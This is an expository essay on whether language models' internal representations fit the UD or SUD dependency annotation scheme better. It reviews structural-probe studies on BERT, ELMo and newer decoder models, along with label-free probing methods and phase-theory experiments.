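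This method also has drawbacks. A parser that misses the group "chased the cat from the room" isn't penalized, even if it was trained on SUD, because the group is not in the shared tree. The more the schemes disagree, the less there is to score. Without labels, the method also can't detect when the head and dependent in "big house" are reversed, because the words form the same group either way. Above all, it needs a gold tree for every scheme involved. *Cross-Framework Evaluation for Statistical Parsing*, by Tsarfaty, Nivre and Andersson, extended it to parsers that produce other kinds of structure, but each parser still had a treebank in its own scheme. Nobody has annotated a treebank in a language model's own scheme.

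Even within one scheme, equal percentages can mean different things. Nivre and Fang, in *Universal Dependency Evaluation*, argue that attachment scores favour languages that express grammar through separate words. The Finnish sentence for the dog chasing the cat from the room has four words. If a parser wrongly attaches the word for "room" to the word for "cat", it loses a quarter of the marks in Finnish but only a ninth in English, where the articles and the preposition also count towards the score.

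### Four kinds of difference

Two sets of categories can differ in more than which word they treat as the head. Knowledge engineers, who turn what experts know into databases and software, classified such differences long before anyone asked about a language model's categories. In *Detecting Mismatches among Experts' Ontologies acquired through Knowledge Elicitation*, Hameed, Sleeman and Preece interviewed four people who advised others on choosing computers, and compared three existing classifications of mismatches between such experts' categories. Those classifications also help with UD and SUD, but for testing a model it matters most whether one scheme can be translated into the other and what the translation loses.

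In a clause with one auxiliary, UD's aux link and SUD's comp:aux link join the same two words in opposite directions. Either can be worked out from the other, so converting between them loses no information. One of the classifications, by Pepijn Visser and colleagues, calls this a structure mismatch, in which two people recognise the same classes but connect them differently. Two schemes can also use one term for different concepts, which is a category in the classification by Mildred Shaw and Brian Gaines. In 2018, SUD used the label dep for phrases that might be either arguments or modifiers, while UD used it for links that annotators could not classify at all. SUD now calls its own category udep.

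Even when one annotation scheme can be translated into another without loss, the choice between them may affect a system that has to learn the categories. Wisniewski and Lacroix trained parsers on Universal Dependencies (UD) trees and on versions with one construction annotated differently. The difference changed the unlabelled attachment score by 0.66 points on average, and by 8.1 points for coordination in Latin. The UD version did better in 58 per cent of the comparisons.

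Sometimes one scheme makes finer distinctions than the other, which Visser and colleagues call an aggregation-level mismatch. UD has separate labels for the subjects of "This apple is good for you" and "Eating this apple is good for you", because one is a noun phrase and the other a clause. SUD calls both subj. Translating into SUD is easy because it only merges the two labels, but translating back requires the word class of the subject and sometimes its context. If the tree lacks the information needed, the translator has to guess. This happens with the order of "would" and "have", because SUD is finer than UD for chains of auxiliaries.

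The categories of two schemes can also overlap only partly. UD sorts the phrases that depend on a verb partly by their form, while SUD sorts them only by whether they are arguments (comp) or modifiers (mod).

| Phrase that depends on the verb | UD label | SUD label |
|---|---|---|
| relied **on the dog** | obl | comp |
| slept **in the room** | obl | mod |
| said **that the dog left** | ccomp | comp |
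| left **because the dog barked** | advcl | mod |

UD's obl covers both arguments and modifiers, and SUD's comp covers both prepositional phrases and clauses, so neither set of labels determines the other. Converting to UD loses less, because a program can usually tell a prepositional phrase from a clause by its words. Converting to SUD requires judging whether a phrase is an argument or a modifier, and linguists disagree about many cases, including "from the room". A converted treebank labels such phrases udep, which leaves the distinction unmarked to avoid a wrong label. Some UD treebanks, such as those for French and Czech, preserve the distinction because their annotators recorded it in an extra label.

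The hardest case is a category with no counterpart in the other scheme. In "We must act today in order to preserve tomorrow", SUD treats "order" as the object of "in", as in any prepositional phrase, and adds a note that the two words form an idiom. UD joins them with the label "fixed" and has no way to express the relation between a preposition and its noun inside an idiom. A converter can either drop that relation or extend UD. SUD's designers chose to extend UD, and their converter stores what UD has no label for in a spare column of the UD file. This keeps the information, but a test that scores only standard UD links will miss it.

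Most pairs of schemes probably mix all four kinds, as UD and SUD do, so we have to ask whether each category translates in each direction, rather than whether one whole scheme translates into another.

AI alignment research has no agreed formal definition of an ontology mismatch, but some recent work defines when one ontology can be translated into another. *Natural Latents* (2025) considers two agents that make the same predictions about what they observe but explain it with different hidden variables. Syntactic heads are hidden variables too, since nobody observes them and both annotation schemes describe the same strings of words. The paper gives conditions that guarantee one agent's variables are a function of the other's, and the guarantee still applies if the conditions hold only approximately.

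*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) uses a narrower definition, in which an ontology describes a situation by a list of numbers, one for each feature. A linear ontology translation is a single linear map that turns one ontology's list into the other's in every situation. For example, if each subject label is 1 when it applies and 0 when it does not, subj is nsubj plus the label for clausal subjects, so a linear translation from UD into SUD exists for these labels. None exists in the other direction, because either UD label could apply when subj is 1.

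The two definitions can disagree. An ontology with only the features "subject" and "passive clause" determines "subject of a passive clause" but has no linear translation for it, because the third feature is the product of the first two, and no linear map can compute that product from them.

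## Whether language models fit one scheme better than the other

A language model doesn't contain a finished UD or SUD tree, so researchers compare how easily each scheme's trees can be recovered from its internal states. Kulmizev and colleagues found that UD trees were easier to recover in most of the languages they tried. This is the main evidence that language models fit one scheme better than the other, but how much it shows about the models depends on the details of the structural probe used to recover the trees.

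### Trees as distances

The structural probe of Hewitt and Manning treats a tree as a set of distances, where the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an informal explanation of the method, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The sentence contains the string "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one who has no food. In the tree, "chef" is one link from "was" and "store" is four links away, so a model that represented these distances could avoid concluding that the store was out of food.

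The distances also determine the links, because two words are linked in the tree when the distance between them is 1. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) proves that each undirected tree corresponds to exactly one set of distances.

Let hᵢ be the model's vector for word i, and let d(i, j) be the distance between words i and j in the gold tree. The probe is a matrix B that transforms each vector into a new one. Hewitt and Manning look for a B such that, for every pair of words,

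‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ d(i, j)

The left side is the squared straight-line distance between the two transformed vectors. To find B, they minimise the total error over a treebank:

Σ over sentences of (1/n²) Σᵢ,ⱼ | d(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

Here n is the number of words in the sentence. Dividing by n² stops long sentences, which have many more pairs of words, from dominating the total. The model's weights stay fixed, and the same B has to work for every sentence.

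Hewitt and Manning square the distance because this worked better in practice, and they left the explanation to future work. One reason is that ordinary distances can't fit some trees exactly. In the UD tree for "The dog has chased the cat from the room", "dog", "cat" and "room" are each one link from "chased" and two links from each other. With ordinary distances, "chased" would have to lie halfway between "dog" and "cat", and also halfway between "cat" and "room". That would put "dog" and "room" at the same point, although they should be two units apart.

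Squared distances avoid this problem. We can give every link in the tree its own direction, at right angles to all the others. We then place each word by starting at the root and moving 1 unit in the direction of each link on the path to that word. "Dog" and "room" are each 1 unit from "chased", in perpendicular directions, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between them is 1 + 1 = 2, which equals the number of links between them in the tree.

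To recover the direction of each link, Hewitt and Manning train a second probe for depth, the number of links between a word and the root. It has its own matrix, C, and aims for

‖Chᵢ‖² ≈ depth(i)

by minimising

Σ over sentences of (1/n) Σᵢ | depth(i) − ‖Chᵢ‖² |

This probe correctly identified the root as the shallowest word in up to 90.1 per cent of sentences with the larger BERT model, compared with 54.3 per cent with ELMo's context-free word vectors. The root is usually a verb, and a probe can often recognise a verb from the word alone, so part of the success at predicting depth probably comes from word classes rather than sentence structure.

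Kulmizev and colleagues combine the two probes' predictions into a directed tree. For each pair of words, they allow only the shallower word to be the head of the deeper one, and they give the reverse link a score of minus infinity. The allowed link's score is minus the predicted distance, so closer pairs score higher. They add an artificial root above the sentence and connect it only to the shallowest word. The Chu–Liu–Edmonds algorithm then finds the tree with the highest total score in which every word has one head.

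Mistakes about depth can therefore make the algorithm miss a correct link. If the depth probe places "cat" below "the" in the tree, the algorithm cannot make "cat" the head of "the", no matter how close together the distance probe places them.

### How the scheme enters the target

The gold distances and depths come from an annotated tree, so UD and SUD give the probe different numbers to reproduce. The table shows some of them for the example sentence.

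| Target | UD | SUD |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from "chased" to "room" | 1 | 2 |
| Distance from "dog" to "has" | 2 | 1 |
| Distance from "dog" to "room" | 2 | 4 |
| Distance from the first "the" to the last | 4 | 6 |
| Depth of "chased" | 0 | 1 |
| Depth of "has" | 1 | 0 |
| Depth of "room" | 1 | 3 |
| Depth of the last "the" | 2 | 4 |

The two trees share six of their eight links, but the training targets differ more than that suggests, because 24 of the sentence's 36 word pairs have different distances under the two schemes. The average distance is 2.4 links in UD and 2.8 in SUD. Even in the sentence about the chef, the distance between "chef" and "was" depends on the scheme, because UD attaches both to the predicate "out of food", which puts them two links apart instead of one.

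Kulmizev and colleagues trained separate probes for UD and SUD on the same sentences and vectors, and scored each probe against its own scheme. They therefore did not penalize a SUD probe for making "has" the head of "chased". They compared how well a linear transformation of the model's vectors could reproduce each scheme's targets.

### BERT and ELMo in 13 languages

The experiment covered Arabic, Basque, Chinese, English, Finnish, Hebrew, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Swedish and Turkish. The treebanks ranged from 3,664 sentences in Turkish to 48,814 in Russian. One model was multilingual BERT, a single 12-layer network that Google trained on the Wikipedias of 104 languages. The other was ELMo, which used a separate, smaller model for each language, trained on 20 million words.

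Kulmizev and colleagues fitted the probes to each layer separately and to a weighted average of all the layers, with weights learned during training. Their main measure was the UAS.

Averaged over languages, UD did better than SUD from BERT's third layer and ELMo's second onward. BERT's largest gap in a single layer was 3 points, in layer 7, and the gap in its weighted average of layers was 4 points. The difference was statistically significant for the weighted averages of both models. BERT's best single layers were usually the seventh and eighth, and the weighted average tended to do better still. BERT's best scores were above 79 per cent in some languages, while ELMo's highest was 65 per cent, for Hindi.

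These averages hide large differences between languages. In BERT's seventh and eighth layers, UD led by more than 10 points in Italian and Japanese. Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish leaned towards SUD, mostly in BERT's first four and last two layers. In the middle layers, where the probes worked best, this lean was very small for Basque and Turkish and almost absent for Finnish. The researchers conclude that Basque is closer to SUD and that Turkish, Finnish and Korean show no clear preference.

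The Turkish scores in the paper don't match this description. A passage on treebank size gives scores of 52 for UD and 43 for SUD, which puts UD nine points ahead in a language that the rest of the paper treats as an exception. The appendices don't resolve the discrepancy. They contain only plots without commentary, and their additional probing experiment cut every treebank to the size of the Turkish one, which left the Turkish data unchanged. An error in the quoted numbers seems the most likely explanation, because the paper describes Turkish as an exception several times and gives these scores only once.

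In that additional experiment, every language had only 3,664 training sentences. The gap between UD and SUD was almost the same, so it does not depend on the large treebanks.

### Taller trees

SUD trees are usually taller than UD trees. A tree's height is the number of links on the longest path down from its root. The example sentence's tree has a height of two in UD and four in SUD. Across the 13 treebanks, the average height was 4.2 in UD and 5.9 in SUD. The table gives the figures for the nine languages that Kulmizev and colleagues single out as strong cases or exceptions. Adpositions are prepositions and postpositions.

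| Language | Adpositions (% of words) | UD height | SUD height | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 25 | 4.40 | 8.18 | UD, strongly |
| Hindi | 22 | 4.25 | 7.41 | UD, strongly |
| Chinese | 5 | 4.30 | 6.56 | UD, strongly |
| Hebrew | 14 | 5.07 | 7.30 | UD, strongly |
| Italian | 14 | 4.21 | 6.28 | UD, strongly |
| Finnish | 2 | 3.42 | 4.22 | no clear preference |
| Basque | 2 | 3.49 | 4.18 | SUD |
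| Turkish | 3 | 3.01 | 3.37 | no clear preference |
| Korean | 2 | 3.86 | 4.07 | no clear preference |

The researchers compared how much taller the SUD trees were in each language with the size of UD's lead. The correlation was 0.82, so the difference in height statistically accounts for about two thirds of the variation in UD's lead between languages. This correlation is a rough estimate because it is based on only 13 languages, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.94. The researchers concluded that UD's shorter trees largely explain the preference for UD.

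The correlation doesn't show whether the effect comes from the model or the probe. SUD trees are taller mainly because function words stand between content words, so the difference in height is larger in languages with more function words. In the paper's treebank figures, the correlation between the share of adpositions and the increase in height is about 0.90. If BERT represented "chased" as the head of "has" and "room" as the head of "from", UD's advantage would also be largest in languages with many function words. In Korean the two trees are nearly identical, so even a strong preference would hardly affect the scores.

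Tall trees would plausibly be harder for this probe. In the ideal arrangement, where each link has its own direction, a word's position is the sum of the steps for all the links above it. The last "the" in the example has two links above it in UD and four in SUD. For a SUD probe to place it correctly, the word's vector has to contain information about "room", "from", "chased" and "has", whereas a UD probe needs information only about "room" and "chased".

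Depth also seems to lower the probe's accuracy within a single scheme. Diego-Simón and colleagues tested UD probes on BERT and two newer models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, and accuracy fell as the head's depth in the tree increased. At a depth of ten links, the probe was about as accurate as a baseline that used the model's raw vectors with no trained matrix. All the gold labels followed UD, so a preference for one scheme cannot explain this decline. A scheme that places more words deep in the tree should score lower for the same reason.

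Several details in Kulmizev and colleagues' error analysis fit this explanation. UD and SUD did equally well on sentences of up to ten words, and SUD fell behind only as sentences got longer. Short sentences also contain auxiliaries and prepositions, so a general preference for content words as heads should be visible there too. The SUD probe was also slightly better at finding the root and the words directly below it. If BERT clearly placed main verbs above their auxiliaries, one would expect the UD probe to be better at this, although auxiliaries may be easier to recognise because there are so few of them.

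Both schemes attach "the" to "room" with a target distance of 1, yet determiners, mostly articles, were among the words for which UD had the largest advantage. A preference about the head of "the room" cannot explain this, because the schemes agree on it. Determiners that follow a preposition sit deeper in SUD trees, which would make them harder to place. The result is still compatible with BERT having a preference for UD, because one matrix has to fit the whole tree, and a poor fit for prepositions could also spoil the fit for articles. But it shows that a low score on one kind of link may come from the annotation of other links.

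The best evidence for a preference in the model comes from nouns and prepositions. In UD, attaching "from" to "room" is easy, and the difficult decision is whether to attach "room" to "chased" or "cat". In SUD, attaching "room" to "from" is easy, and the difficult decision is where to attach "from". UD should therefore do better on prepositions and SUD on nouns. UD did much better on prepositions, but it didn't do worse on nouns. Kulmizev and colleagues suggest that direct links between content words suit the models' representations. However, these nouns are also deeper in SUD trees, so the probe's trouble with depth could have cancelled out SUD's expected advantage.

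A test on sentences like "The dog has barked" would help separate the explanations. In UD, the tree is a chain from "the" to "dog" to "barked" to "has". SUD swaps the last two words, so the two trees have the same height and the same set of distances. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that structural probes tend to link words that are close together in the sentence, which should favour SUD here because all its links join neighbouring words. If probes trained and tested only on such sentences still did better with UD, tree shape could not be the reason.

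### Parsers trained on both schemes

Another possibility is that SUD trees are harder for any system to learn. To check this, Kulmizev and colleagues trained UDify, a parser built on BERT, on both versions of the treebanks. Its average UAS was 89.9 for UD and 89.6 for SUD. When the label on each link also had to be correct, the averages were 86.5 for UD and 86.8 for SUD. Neither difference was statistically significant.

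This is good evidence against the idea that SUD trees are inherently harder. It is weaker evidence that BERT fits UD better, because UDify differs from the probe in two ways. Training UDify changes BERT's weights, so the parser can reorganise the vectors to suit either scheme. UDify also scores each possible pair of head and dependent directly, and doesn't need the distances between all the words to add up correctly. It can therefore attach "the" to "room" without any information about the links above "room".

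Changing the method can alter scores more than changing the scheme does. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* compared the structural probe with a simple parser that had the same number and arrangement of trainable weights. The parser had a higher UUAS in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English, although the probe did better on another measure. By comparison, Kulmizev and colleagues found an average gap of at most 4 points between UD and SUD. Training such a parser on both schemes, without changing BERT, would test more directly than UDify whether BERT fits one scheme better.

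SUD has a small advantage in research on parsers that don't use a language model. Tuora, Przepiórkowski and Leczkowski (2021), in *Comparing Learnability of Two Dependency Schemes*, trained five parsers on the UD and SUD versions of 21 treebanks in 18 languages. They made 210 comparisons between the schemes, using both labelled and unlabelled attachment scores. SUD did better in 146 and UD in 64. Of the 58 differences that were statistically significant at a strict threshold, 46 favoured SUD.

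The advantage depended on the type of parser. The two parsers that build a tree through a sequence of small decisions did about as well with either scheme. The three that score possible links and search for the best complete tree did better with SUD in 36 of 40 significant comparisons, but the average difference in UAS was only 0.4 to 0.6 points.

The higher-scoring scheme also varied by language, even between closely related languages. In English, SUD led by 1 to 2 points of UAS with all five parsers, while in German, UD led with all five by 0.5 to 2 points. Italian allows a closer comparison with the probes because both studies used the ISDT treebank, in slightly different versions. All five parsers scored higher on it with UD, but by less than one point, whereas the BERT probe scored more than ten points higher with UD.

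SUD's advantage with parsers may be due to its smaller set of labels rather than its choice of heads. Having fewer labels to distinguish makes the task easier for a parser that learns links and labels together. In one English treebank, after Tuora and colleagues simplified the labels for scoring, UD had 36 labels and SUD had 25. For four of the five parsers, SUD's advantage in UAS was larger in treebanks where it simplified the labelling more. The structural probe doesn't learn labels, so it doesn't benefit from having fewer of them.

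Tuora and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the difference in tree depth and the difference in parser accuracy. This supports the view that the height effect is due more to how the structural probe works than to a general difficulty in learning tall trees. However, their sample consisted mostly of Indo-European languages and did not include Japanese, the language for which SUD increases tree height the most.

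Earlier experiments usually changed one construction at a time. Most of those that Tuora and colleagues review found function words easier to learn as heads, but there were exceptions. In Wisniewski and Lacroix's experiments, UD did better in most comparisons but worse in three quarters of languages for constructions such as "is nice", where UD makes "nice" the head. Wisniewski and Lacroix also tested whether simple properties of a scheme could predict which version a parser would learn better. Average dependency length predicted this correctly only 44 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

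Most of UD's advantage with the structural probe probably arises because SUD trees are taller and the method handles depth badly. BERT's representations may still fit UD somewhat better, since nobody has measured the gap with tree shape held constant. But the 4-point difference is not enough to conclude that BERT treats content words as heads.

### Labels for who did what to whom

The choice of labels can also affect probes for meaning. Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, studied semantic roles, which describe how each participant is involved in an event. In "John gave Mary a book" and "Mary was given a book by John", the word order differs but John is the giver in both. Researchers have developed several sets of labels for these roles, and Kuznetsov and Gurevych call each set a formalism.

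Unlike UD and SUD, PropBank, VerbNet and FrameNet differ mainly in how finely they divide roles. In "The woman bought a book", PropBank labels the woman "Arg0", a numbered role whose exact meaning depends on the verb. VerbNet labels her "Agent", a role shared across many verbs, and FrameNet labels her "Buyer", a role specific to buying situations. In the English data for the experiment, PropBank had 5 role labels, VerbNet 23 and FrameNet 189.

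Kuznetsov and Gurevych used text that had annotations in all three formalisms, so differences between texts could not explain the results. The English data contained about 23,900 labelled participants and the German data about 5,500. The language model was again multilingual BERT with its weights fixed. For each formalism, they trained a linear classifier to predict the role from a weighted mixture of BERT's layers. The mixture weights showed which layers the classifier relied on for each formalism, which a score alone would not show.

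"A Matter of Framing" reports that the choice of formalism affected probing results in ways that made linguistic sense. Probing even detected differences between the English and German versions of the same formalism. It is hard to say how much of the formalism's effect comes from the number of labels, because FrameNet's classifier had to choose among far more roles than PropBank's. Either way, the layer where BERT seems to encode roles can depend on whose labels the probe uses, which makes the results harder to interpret.

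A fourth approach, Semantic Proto-Roles, replaces a single role label with ratings of 11 properties, such as whether the participant acted deliberately. Contrary to earlier probing studies, Kuznetsov and Gurevych could also extract these properties from BERT.

### No repeat on current models

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have repeated the UD–SUD comparison on current decoder models, which generate text from left to right. Recent studies have applied structural probes to such models, but each used only one scheme. Diego-Simón and colleagues used UD for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. Chen and Chin also trained their probes on UD, for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Vigneaux and colleagues used the older Stanford-style trees. The direct evidence about UD and SUD therefore comes from BERT and ELMo, which are much smaller than current models and work differently.

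The difference in reading direction could matter a great deal. BERT uses the words on both sides when it computes a word's vector, while a decoder uses only the word itself and those before it. Suppose a sentence begins "The dog has chased the cat from the". If the next word is "room", the phrase "from the room" probably goes with "chased". If it is "shelter", the phrase may describe the cat. A SUD probe has to predict whether "from" attaches to "chased" or "cat" using the vector for "from", which a decoder computes before it reads the noun. A UD probe can use the noun's vector, which the decoder computes after reading the noun.

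An English decoder computes a preposition's vector before it reads the noun, so it might show a large UD advantage on prepositional phrases regardless of which word it treats as the head. In Japanese, postpositions follow their nouns, so a decoder has already read the noun when it computes the postposition's vector. If the UD advantage in decoders were much larger for English prepositions than for Japanese postpositions, reading order would be a likely cause.

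Repeating the comparison with newer probes could be more informative. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) introduced the second probe that Diego-Simón and colleagues used, which also learns each link's direction and type. With it, researchers could compare the schemes without a separate depth probe, but they would have to control for SUD's smaller set of labels, as with the parsers.

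Even if a model clearly fit one scheme better on such a test, that might not affect how well it handles grammar. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, examined 32 open-weight models and found that the syntactic information they could extract with probes did not predict how well the models did on targeted tests of English grammar. If a model's overall probing score is such a poor predictor of its performance on grammar, a difference of a few points between UD and SUD is unlikely to be a much better one.

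## Finding structure in a model that the labels leave out

Comparing UD with SUD shows at most which of two existing schemes suits a model better. If the model groups words and phrases in some other way, both probes will score lower and neither will show how the model groups them. To find out, researchers have withheld most of the labels, tested probes on sentences where the labels should stay the same, or tried different labels. More recent methods use labels only to describe the results.

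### Yes-or-no labels

Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, trained probes that had to form their own categories. In one experiment, the probe received a model's internal states for noun phrases and was trained only to detect whether each phrase was a named entity, such as "Pierre Vinken". The researchers withheld the annotations for the type of entity, such as person or organisation. Their method, latent subclass learning, made the probe use 32 unnamed classes to reach its answer. They then looked at which phrases shared a class.

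An ordinary yes-or-no probe has one list of weights, w, and computes

P(yes | x) = σ(w · x)

where x is the model's vector and σ turns any number into a probability. Latent subclass learning has a separate list of weights, Wᵢ, for each class i, and computes

P(yes | x) = σ(log Σᵢ exp(Wᵢ · x))

If S is the sum, this probability equals S / (1 + S), so one high class score is enough for a confident "yes". A phrase that scores 3 on one class and very low on the others gets a probability of about 95 per cent, whichever class has the high score. The yes-or-no labels don't favour any class, so the probe can use one class for people and another for dates if the model's vectors already separate them.

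The probe could also put everything in one class. To prevent this, Michael and colleagues added two penalties based on entropy, H. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and log N when N classes share it equally. If C(x) is the set of class probabilities for example x, the penalties are

- spread: log N − H(average of C(x))
- clarity: average of H(C(x))

The spread penalty is low when the examples as a whole use many classes evenly, and the clarity penalty is low when each example falls clearly into one class. The table shows the results for named entities in the larger BERT model. The effective number of classes accounts for how evenly the examples fill them, and it is 9.7 for the human labels.

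| Penalties used | Effective number of classes | Classes sharing each example | Yes-or-no accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 1.5 | 96% |
| Spread only | 4.8 | 31.2 | 96% |
| Clarity only | 1.0 | 1.0 | 93% |
| Both | 7.0 | 1.1 | 88% |

With the spread penalty alone, the probe divided each phrase almost evenly among all 32 classes, which lowers the penalty without sorting the phrases. With the clarity penalty alone, it put every phrase in one class. Both penalties together produced about seven distinct classes, but the probe became less accurate at its original task.

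The researchers compared the classes with the human labels using an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a class contains most of the examples with one label and few others. ELMo's vectors produced a clear class for people, with a score of 0.81. BERT scored only 0.48 because its classes mixed people with countries and nationalities, but it scored higher than ELMo on dates (0.70 against 0.38). Neither model's classes matched the labels for events, laws or languages, where no score was above 0.03. Both models are now mainly of historical interest, so these results are better evidence about the method than about current language models.

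The classes also departed from the human scheme in how they grouped numbers. The annotators separated cardinals ("three") from ordinals ("third"), but with both models the probe grouped small cardinals with ordinals and put larger cardinals elsewhere, with the boundary at about seven. An ordinary probe trained on the human labels could not have revealed this. The division may reflect a sense of size, as the researchers suggest, but newspapers also tend to spell out small numbers and print large ones in digits, so spelling could explain part of it.

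For semantic roles, the human labels had 8.7 effective classes, while the probe found 18.7 with BERT and 22.4 with ELMo. It split the core roles in particular. PropBank's label for the doer of an action covers buyers, runners and many others, so a finer division makes sense. However, the subdivision was not clean, because a phrase with that label shared it with only about half of its class.

The large number of classes is weak evidence alone, because the spread penalty pushes the probe to make more of them. In a test on coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing), the human scheme has only one positive label, but the probe found an effective 14 to 16 classes. BERT's context-free word vectors produced only 1.6 under the same penalties. The extra classes therefore depend on something in the contextual vectors, but they may not be categories that the model uses.

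Latent subclass learning also relies on human labels to select its examples. For syntax, the positive examples were pairs of words that UD links, and the negative examples came from pairs it doesn't link. In "The dog has chased the cat from the room", "chased" and "room" would be a positive pair, while "chased" and "from", which SUD links, could only be a negative one. The method can therefore sort UD's links into new types, but it can't detect that a model links different words. With BERT, it tended to group subjects with objects and other phrases that depend on a verb. It also tended to group prepositions with articles, adjectives and possessives. These words usually come before their heads in English under UD, so the group may reflect word order rather than a grammatical category.

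Michael and colleagues describe their test as having high specificity but low power. If the probe finds a familiar category without being given its label, that category is probably prominent in the model's vectors, but little can be concluded if the probe doesn't find it. On UD's link types, latent subclass learning scored 0.19 with BERT, while an ordinary probe given all the labels scored 0.84. Most of the information the ordinary probe used was available, but it did not affect which classes latent subclass learning produced.

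### Sentences that should have the same distances

A tester can also keep the labels and choose sentences where they don't vary. If two words are equally far apart in two UD trees, a probe that recovers only UD distances should place them equally far apart in both sentences. A consistent difference would have to come from something else in the model's vectors.

Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models*, used this idea to compare "They seemed to annoy him" with "They wanted to annoy him". The two sentences have identical UD trees, with "they" two links from "annoy". Generative grammar, the tradition Noam Chomsky founded, usually gives them different structures. "Wanted" attributes a desire to "they", while "seemed" attributes nothing to "they", as the paraphrase "it seemed that they annoyed him" shows. On the common analysis, "wanted" takes a larger clause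 as its complement, which adds a silent layer between "they" and "annoy".

Kennedy built 33,120 sentences from six verbs of each kind and applied structural probes to BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5. The differences in distance between content words agreed with the larger complement for verbs like "wanted". Distances to the word "to" fit less well, and Kennedy suggests that function words may encode structure differently. The main strength of the design is that the trees are the same for both kinds of verb. But the two groups also differ in meaning, and with only six verbs in each, it is hard to rule out that the probe picked up that difference rather than a silent layer of structure.

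Chen and Chin applied the same approach to 13 newer models. They used 1,000 sets of three questions, such as "What did she think he ate?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and, as a baseline, "What did she see him eat?" "He ate" is a finite clause, because its verb has tense, and "him to eat" is an infinitival clause. The probe distance between the pronoun and its verb was slightly shorter than the baseline in finite clauses and slightly longer in infinitival ones, typically by 0.1 to 0.3 links.

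The number of intervening words can't explain both results. The "to" in "him to eat" could make the infinitival distance longer, but "he ate" and "him eat" both have no intervening words, so the count can't explain why the finite distance is shorter. A few familiar word pairs can't explain it either, because the finite distance was shorter with all 20 embedded verbs in 11 of the models and with at least 18 in the other two.

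### An explanation in terms of phases

Chen and Chin explain the pattern with Chomsky's theory that the grammar builds a sentence in stages called phases. Once a phase is complete, later operations cannot reach most of the material inside it. A finite clause is a phase, whereas an infinitival clause like "him to eat" is not one itself but contains a smaller phase around the verb.

Chen and Chin add their own assumption, that a model's vectors for words inside the same completed phase are closer together. In both clauses, the edge of the smaller phase separates the pronoun from the verb, which should increase the distance between their vectors. Only the finite clause has an outer phase that contains both words, which should reduce the distance. The finite distance becomes shorter than the baseline only if the reduction is larger than the increase. Phase theory doesn't imply that it is, so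 the result is compatible with the theory but doesn't follow from it. Chen and Chin call their explanation "one possible account".

The verbs might also have caused the difference, because "think" and "expect" have different meanings. Chen and Chin therefore compared "What did she expect he ate?" with "What did she expect him to eat?" The infinitival distance was still longer at a majority of layers in all 13 models, by a median of 0.19 to 0.39 links. But the finite distance was not reliably below the baseline this time, and in four models its median was slightly above it. They suggest that "expect" is not a typical verb for finite clauses, which seems reasonable, since "What did she expect he ate?" sounds odd. The control is better evidence that the two clauses differ than that they fall on opposite sides of the baseline.

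For a causal test, they used activation patching, which replaces an internal state with one from a different input. They ran a model on the "expect" question, but at an early layer they replaced the vector for "expect" with the vector for "think" from the matching question. The other words, including "him" and "to", stayed the same. If the model now treated the clause more like a finite one, "him" should move closer to "eat" and farther from "what". Patching in the other direction should have the opposite effects.

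That gives four predictions for each model, and all four held in 8 of the 13 models. If each shift were equally likely to go either way, fewer than one model would pass by chance on average, although models from the same family are not independent. Across all models, 45 of the 52 shifts had the predicted sign. These counts use the largest significant shift near the layer where the original difference was strongest, so they don't show that the effect holds throughout the network. Replacing a verb with another of the same class, such as "think" with "believe", usually had a much smaller effect.

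The models also failed in different ways. In Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, the distance between "what" and the pronoun changed in the wrong direction both when "think" replaced "expect" and when "expect" replaced "think". Three other models failed only when "think" replaced "expect", and only on the distance between the pronoun and its verb. Chen and Chin suggest that the original difference in one of these, Qwen3-4B, had more to do with surface features such as length, but they have no general explanation for the exceptions.

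### UD may already make the distinction

The argument that these results go beyond UD depends on the UD distances being equal, and UD's guidelines suggest that they are not. In "We expect them to change their minds", an example from Universal Dependencies' *xcomp*, "them" (the object) and "change" both depend on "expect", so they are two links apart. The guidelines treat "them" as the object of "expect" because the pronoun is "them" rather than "they" and because it can become the subject of a passive ("they are expected to change their minds").

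The baseline has the same problem for at least some verbs. Chen and Chin's baseline questions used "watch", "make" and "let" as well as "see". Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* includes a sentence with "let it go" in which "it" is the object of "let". The table compares the two ways of counting links.

| Distance | "What did she let him eat?" | "What did she expect him to eat?" | "What did she think he ate?" |
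|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun to its verb, by Chen and Chin's count | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pronoun to its verb, by UD's analysis | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| "What" to pronoun, by Chen and Chin's count | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| "What" to pronoun, by UD's analysis | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Chen and Chin checked their distances with an automatic parser, which found the distance between pronoun and verb constant in 98.8 per cent of the sets. But the parser used an older Stanford-style scheme, while their probes learned from a UD treebank. They say the two schemes agree on the relevant links, but the schemes appear to differ on "expect him to eat". They mention the analysis in which "him" attaches to "expect", and reply that the design only needs the distance to stay constant across the three questions, but under UD's analysis the distance changes.

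A probe that had learned UD should therefore find "he" closer to "ate" than "him" is to "eat", which is what happened. UD does not predict that the infinitival distance will be longer than the baseline, but the extra word "to" could explain that, since Diego-Simón and colleagues found that structural probes are sensitive to how many words separate a pair. UD and word distance together would then explain the direction of both effects without phases.

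The probes found a difference of a few tenths of a link, not the whole link expected of a UD probe. This is not a very serious objection, because even at their best layers the probes recovered only 56 to 67 per cent of UD links, and a probe that fits UD imperfectly may well detect a small part of the difference.

The distance between "what" and the pronoun supports Chen and Chin more strongly. This distance is shorter in UD's analysis of the finite question, but the probe distance was longer in all 13 models. Chen and Chin attribute this to the larger number of phase boundaries between "what" and its original position in the lower clause.

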